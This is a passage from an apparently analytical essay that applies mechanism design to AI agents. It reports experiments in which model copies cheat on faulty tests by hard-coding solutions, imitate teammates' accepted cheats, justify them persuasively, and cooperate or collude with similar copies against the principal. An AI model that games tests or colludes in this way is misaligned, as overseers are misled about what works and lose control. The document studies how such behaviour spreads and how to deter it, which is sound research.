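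Tirole expects most hidden transfers between colluding parties to be non-monetary. For example, a coding agent and a reviewing agent that regularly swap roles could trade approvals. Long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, which is how Tirole explains the use of consulting firms and the rotation of civil servants between posts. A principal with AI agents can easily get the same protection by pairing workers with reviewers at random and giving them no shared memory.

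Collusion also limits what a principal can gain from correlated information. In the earlier example of side bets, two agents each have a job that costs 6 or 10, and the principal pays only 8 per job on average by rewarding matching reports. Now suppose that the agents know each other's costs and pool their pay, and that the principal always buys both jobs.

1. The jobs cost the same to do whatever the agents report, so the pair makes whichever reports bring in the most money. To remove this temptation, the total payment has to be the same for all reports.
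2. An agent with a costly job takes part only if it gets 10 on average. The principal could give it more than half of the total when the reports differ, but then an agent with a cheap job would also claim a high cost.
3. The total therefore has to be 20, or 10 per job, as if the costs were unrelated.

If a finished job is worth 12 to the principal, collusion cuts her profit from 4 per job to 2. She does better to offer a flat 6, which earns her 3 per job on average but leaves the costly jobs undone, even though they were worth doing.

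*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998; published in *Econometrica* in 2000) finds the same conflict in a more general model. Two agents report to the principal how much they value a public good, and an outside party offers them a side contract that specifies what to report and how to compensate each other. The agents cannot prove to each other what they know, so the side contract has to give them a reason to be honest with the outside party. A scheme is collusion-proof if the outside party cannot do better than offering no side contract. Laffont and Martimort prove that the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof schemes, because any outcome she could reach by letting the agents collude, she can also reach with a collusion-proof scheme.

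Crémer and McLean showed that a principal whose agents cannot collude can extract their whole surplus if there is any correlation between them, however small. When agents can collude, a slight correlation is worth only slightly more to her than none. When the correlation is nearly perfect, she can again extract almost the whole surplus. The agents' reports then rarely differ, so she loses almost nothing by cancelling the project whenever they differ, and this breaks up the collusion.

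That last result relies on colluders being unable to show each other their evidence. Copies that read the same files or each other's logs can show it, so the example with known costs fits them better. But Laffont and Martimort assume that something enforces the side contract, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what colluders can achieve. Agents that meet once and keep no memory would struggle to reach that bound.

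### How one cheat spreads

Agents can copy each other's misconduct without a side contract or a common interest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, about 16,000 of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by writing code specifically for it.

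In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The table shows how often copies of GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in several of these experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the automatic check | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
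| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the last two show that rejecting cheats is a weak remedy. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code fails.

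Telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests also gives them something like permission to cheat. When the record was empty, one sentence saying this was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not get the sentence. This also explains why a third of the agents in Vaid's first team experiment cheated before seeing any teammate's work.

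Imitation is different from a common origin. All these copies had the same weights, so a fixed tendency to cheat cannot explain why so many more cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. They share a susceptibility to bad examples, which the first example triggers. If each copy in a team of 16 independently cheats 7% of the time, at least one cheats in 69% of teams. If the system accepts the cheat and 94% of the agents that see it follow, the average share of cheaters rises from 7% to about 67% in the next round. Testing each agent alone would reveal only the 7% rate.

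Susceptibility varies widely between models. When the record contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. None of the work was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Differences between problems or rounds could explain part of this gap, so the experiments with planted records are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which suggests that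 the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a condition for a cheat to spread. Each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small share x of these are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is about kx. If it does, it produces a working cheat of its own with probability θ₁. Agents that see no cheats solve the task honestly with probability u₀. The share of cheats among the next round's passing submissions is then about Rx, where

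R = kθ₁/u₀.

The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 0.6 on an easy task that agents solve 80% of the time and 2 on a hard task that they solve 25% of the time. The cheat spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. A reviewer that keeps rejected work out of the record lowers R. If it lets through 20% of the cheats and 80% of the honest solutions, R on the hard task falls from 2 to 0.5. Vaid's AI reviewer marked cheats as rejected but left them where other agents could read them, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would stop the spread.

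To test whether cheating passes between different models, Hu and colleagues trained small open models until they cheated, then showed those models' code to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of these sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise its code. On hard tasks, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often as they learned from one another, long after the original source had left, and the comments justifying their cheats became more persuasive. Using several models therefore does not guarantee that a cheat will stay within one.

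Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents are imitating each other or behaving alike because of a common origin. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by others on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may mainly have encouraged what they were doing anyway.

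A principal can test whether misconduct comes from the shared record or from the model by restarting some of the agents without the record. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the misconduct mostly disappears after a restart, the principal should clean up the record, but if it persists, she has to correct the model.

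### Copies that reason alike

Copies can also act together without seeing what the others have done. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people open-ended tasks, such as naming any city in the world, and measured how often two people, or two copies of one model, answered the same way.

| Reward | Two people agree | Two copies agree |
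|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| For the same answer | 31% | 72% |
| For different answers | 4% | 27% |

The copies responded to the reward, but they were much better at matching than at differing. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results.

Two players who try to name the same city harm nobody, and neither has a reason to betray the other. Agents that shirk together may be tempted to betray each other, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) shows that programs can cooperate in this game after seeing only a single number that measures how different they are.

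In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each program has a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is at or below that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one program's threshold drops to 0.9, the gap grows to 0.1, so that program defects 20% of the time and the other 10%. The first program's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. It gains by defecting, but it loses more because its lower threshold makes the other program sometimes defect too.

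*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) extends this idea to agents that estimate how others will decide. Let b be the probability an agent assigns to another agent making the same change it does. An outcome is stable if no agent expects to gain by changing its behaviour, given that each of the others would make the same change with probability b. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, while at b = 1 the agents choose whichever common behaviour is best for them all.

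The effect of b depends on how the principal pays. In the earlier example of relative pay, an agent gets a bonus if it succeeds and its peer fails. Suppose the principal raises that bonus from 1.67 to 2 to be safe. An agent whose peer works earns 0.12 by working and 0.10 by shirking, so it works. If both shirk, each earns 0.40. An agent that considers shirking therefore expects to earn 0.10 + 0.30b from it, and prefers shirking once b exceeds 0.07, so even a slight belief that its peer will follow removes the incentive to work.

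The same belief helps the principal under joint pay, where agents get the bonus only if both succeed. Two agents that decide separately can get stuck shirking under this scheme. But with the earlier bonus of 0.417, an agent starts working if it believes its peer will follow with probability above 0.38.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason this way. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score for their similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores of 60% to 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at 100%. In their reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs rather than the common good, which fits the theory. However, each figure comes from only ten answers, and the models cooperated less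 in a game with more than two players.

Some models cooperated even when they learned that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. A principal who uses relative pay should therefore avoid telling agents how similar they are, and should stop them from telling one another. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

Without a similarity score, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that in repeated games, reasoning models contributed less to a common pool than ordinary language models did. Better reasoning can therefore make agents less likely to collude, unless they conclude that their decisions are linked.

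Similar agents can coordinate without reasoning about each other. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay. The more correlated the predictions are, the worse off consumers become. When customers are sensitive to price, the firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in order to coordinate.

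### Unequal rewards

A contract can also leave agents in a bad equilibrium that they never agreed on and would rather escape. The economist Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that unequal rewards can remove such an equilibrium, even when the agents are identical.

Suppose three agents work on one project and effort costs each of them 1. The project is certain to succeed if all three work. Its chance of success is 0.5 if one shirks, 0.25 if two do and 0.125 if all three do. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays agent i a reward r_i if it does. The reward an agent needs depends on whether it expects the others to work.

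| The other two agents | How much the agent's effort raises the chance of success | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.5 | 2 |
| One works | 0.25 | 4 |
| Both shirk | 0.125 | 8 |

If each agent gets 2, all three work in one equilibrium, and the principal pays 6. But all three shirk in another, because an agent that expects the others to shirk would need 8 to work.

Rewards of 2, 4 and 8, each raised by a tiny amount to break ties, remove the second equilibrium. The agent offered 8 works whatever the others do. The agent offered 4 can infer this, so it works too, and the agent offered 2 works because it can count on both. The principal pays 14 in total. Equal rewards would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total, to achieve the same result.

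Automated contract design may overlook bad equilibria. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train a neural network to set incentives for up to 16 actions per player. For each set of incentives, their method picks the most random equilibrium and evaluates the incentives by its outcome. It does not check whether the same incentives also allow a worse equilibrium.

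The principal does not need Winter's scheme for copies that change their behaviour together. With equal rewards of 2, each copy earns 1 if all work and 0.25 if all shirk, so the copies prefer to work. A reward of 1.15 each would be enough. Paying more than that protects the principal only against agents that decide separately and expect the worst of one another.

If copies do decide separately, for instance because training credits each attempt on its own, the scheme works only if each copy knows its reward. Otherwise, all three run the same policy without information about which role each has. If the fleet starts out shirking, that policy learns from the average reward of 4.67. Effort then raises the expected reward by 0.125 × 4.67, or 0.58, which is less than its cost of 1, so the fleet keeps shirking, just as it would with equal rewards of 4.67. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam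 and colleagues, describes this as a general problem. Agents that share parameters remain alike throughout gradient-based training, which often leads them to a worse equilibrium than they could have reached.

If each copy's prompt states its reward, their shared policy can learn to respond to it. Training first teaches the policy to work when the reward is 8, then when it is 4, and finally when it is 2. Ballestero and colleagues prove that deterministic copies with identical inputs always act alike, so unequal rewards can make copies act differently only by making their inputs different. Deployed copies may be well suited to Winter's scheme, because each can predict what the copy with a reward of 8 will do by considering what it would do with that reward.

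Unequal rewards do not help when the agents as a group gain from shirking, as they do in a tournament with a fixed prize.

### Rewards for reporting and leniency

Competition authorities break up price-fixing cartels by sparing the first member that confesses. Suppose that two agents each gain 4 from joint misconduct, that an audit exposes it 10% of the time, and that exposure costs each of them 20. An agent that stays silent expects 4 − 2 = 2. Under a leniency rule, the first to confess keeps its gain and escapes the sanction, while the other pays the 20. If both confess, one is chosen at random to count as first.

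| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | −16 |
| Confess | 4 | −6 |

Each agent does better to confess whatever the other does. Both can foresee that they will confess and end up with −6, so they have no reason to begin colluding.

Leniency works by setting the agents against each other, so it is as vulnerable to similarity between them as relative pay is. If an agent expects its partner to copy its confession with probability b, its expected payoff from confessing is 4 − 10b, which exceeds the payoff of 2 from silence only if b is below 0.2. Copies that always act together get 0 from honest work, 2 from silent misconduct and −6 from misconduct followed by confession, so they choose silent misconduct.

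A more generous offer would not deter them either. Silent misconduct yields 2, and if confession yielded more, the copies would misbehave in order to confess. The principal has to make silent misconduct unprofitable, which in this example means raising the audit probability above 20%, more than double its current level, or raising the sanction above 40. As with Tirole's supervisor, reports from inside a coalition cannot deter it without some outside evidence.

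Rewards for reporting are more promising when the witness is outside the coalition, for example because it runs on a different model and gains nothing from the misconduct. The reward then only has to make up for the effort of reporting. It should also be smaller than what the offender loses, or two agents could stage a violation and share the profit.

Rewards can also attract false reports. Suppose the principal pays 3 for a confirmed report and her check wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. A false report earns 0.3 on average, so to deter them she has to charge more than 0.33 for each report that the check rejects. Checking is easy when the evidence is a program that anyone can run again, and much harder when it is one agent's account of another's intentions.

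Some models report problems without any reward, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. In the message board incident, however, the Cooperative AI Foundation has found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Vaid did not reward agents for reporting, so it is still unknown whether a reward would change how often they report.

Vaid tested what happens when an honest agent warns its teammates. With one cheater's unlabelled work in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. A warning had much less effect after the system had accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The principal should therefore give agents a way to report a cheat before the system accepts it, and hold back flagged work until she has checked it.
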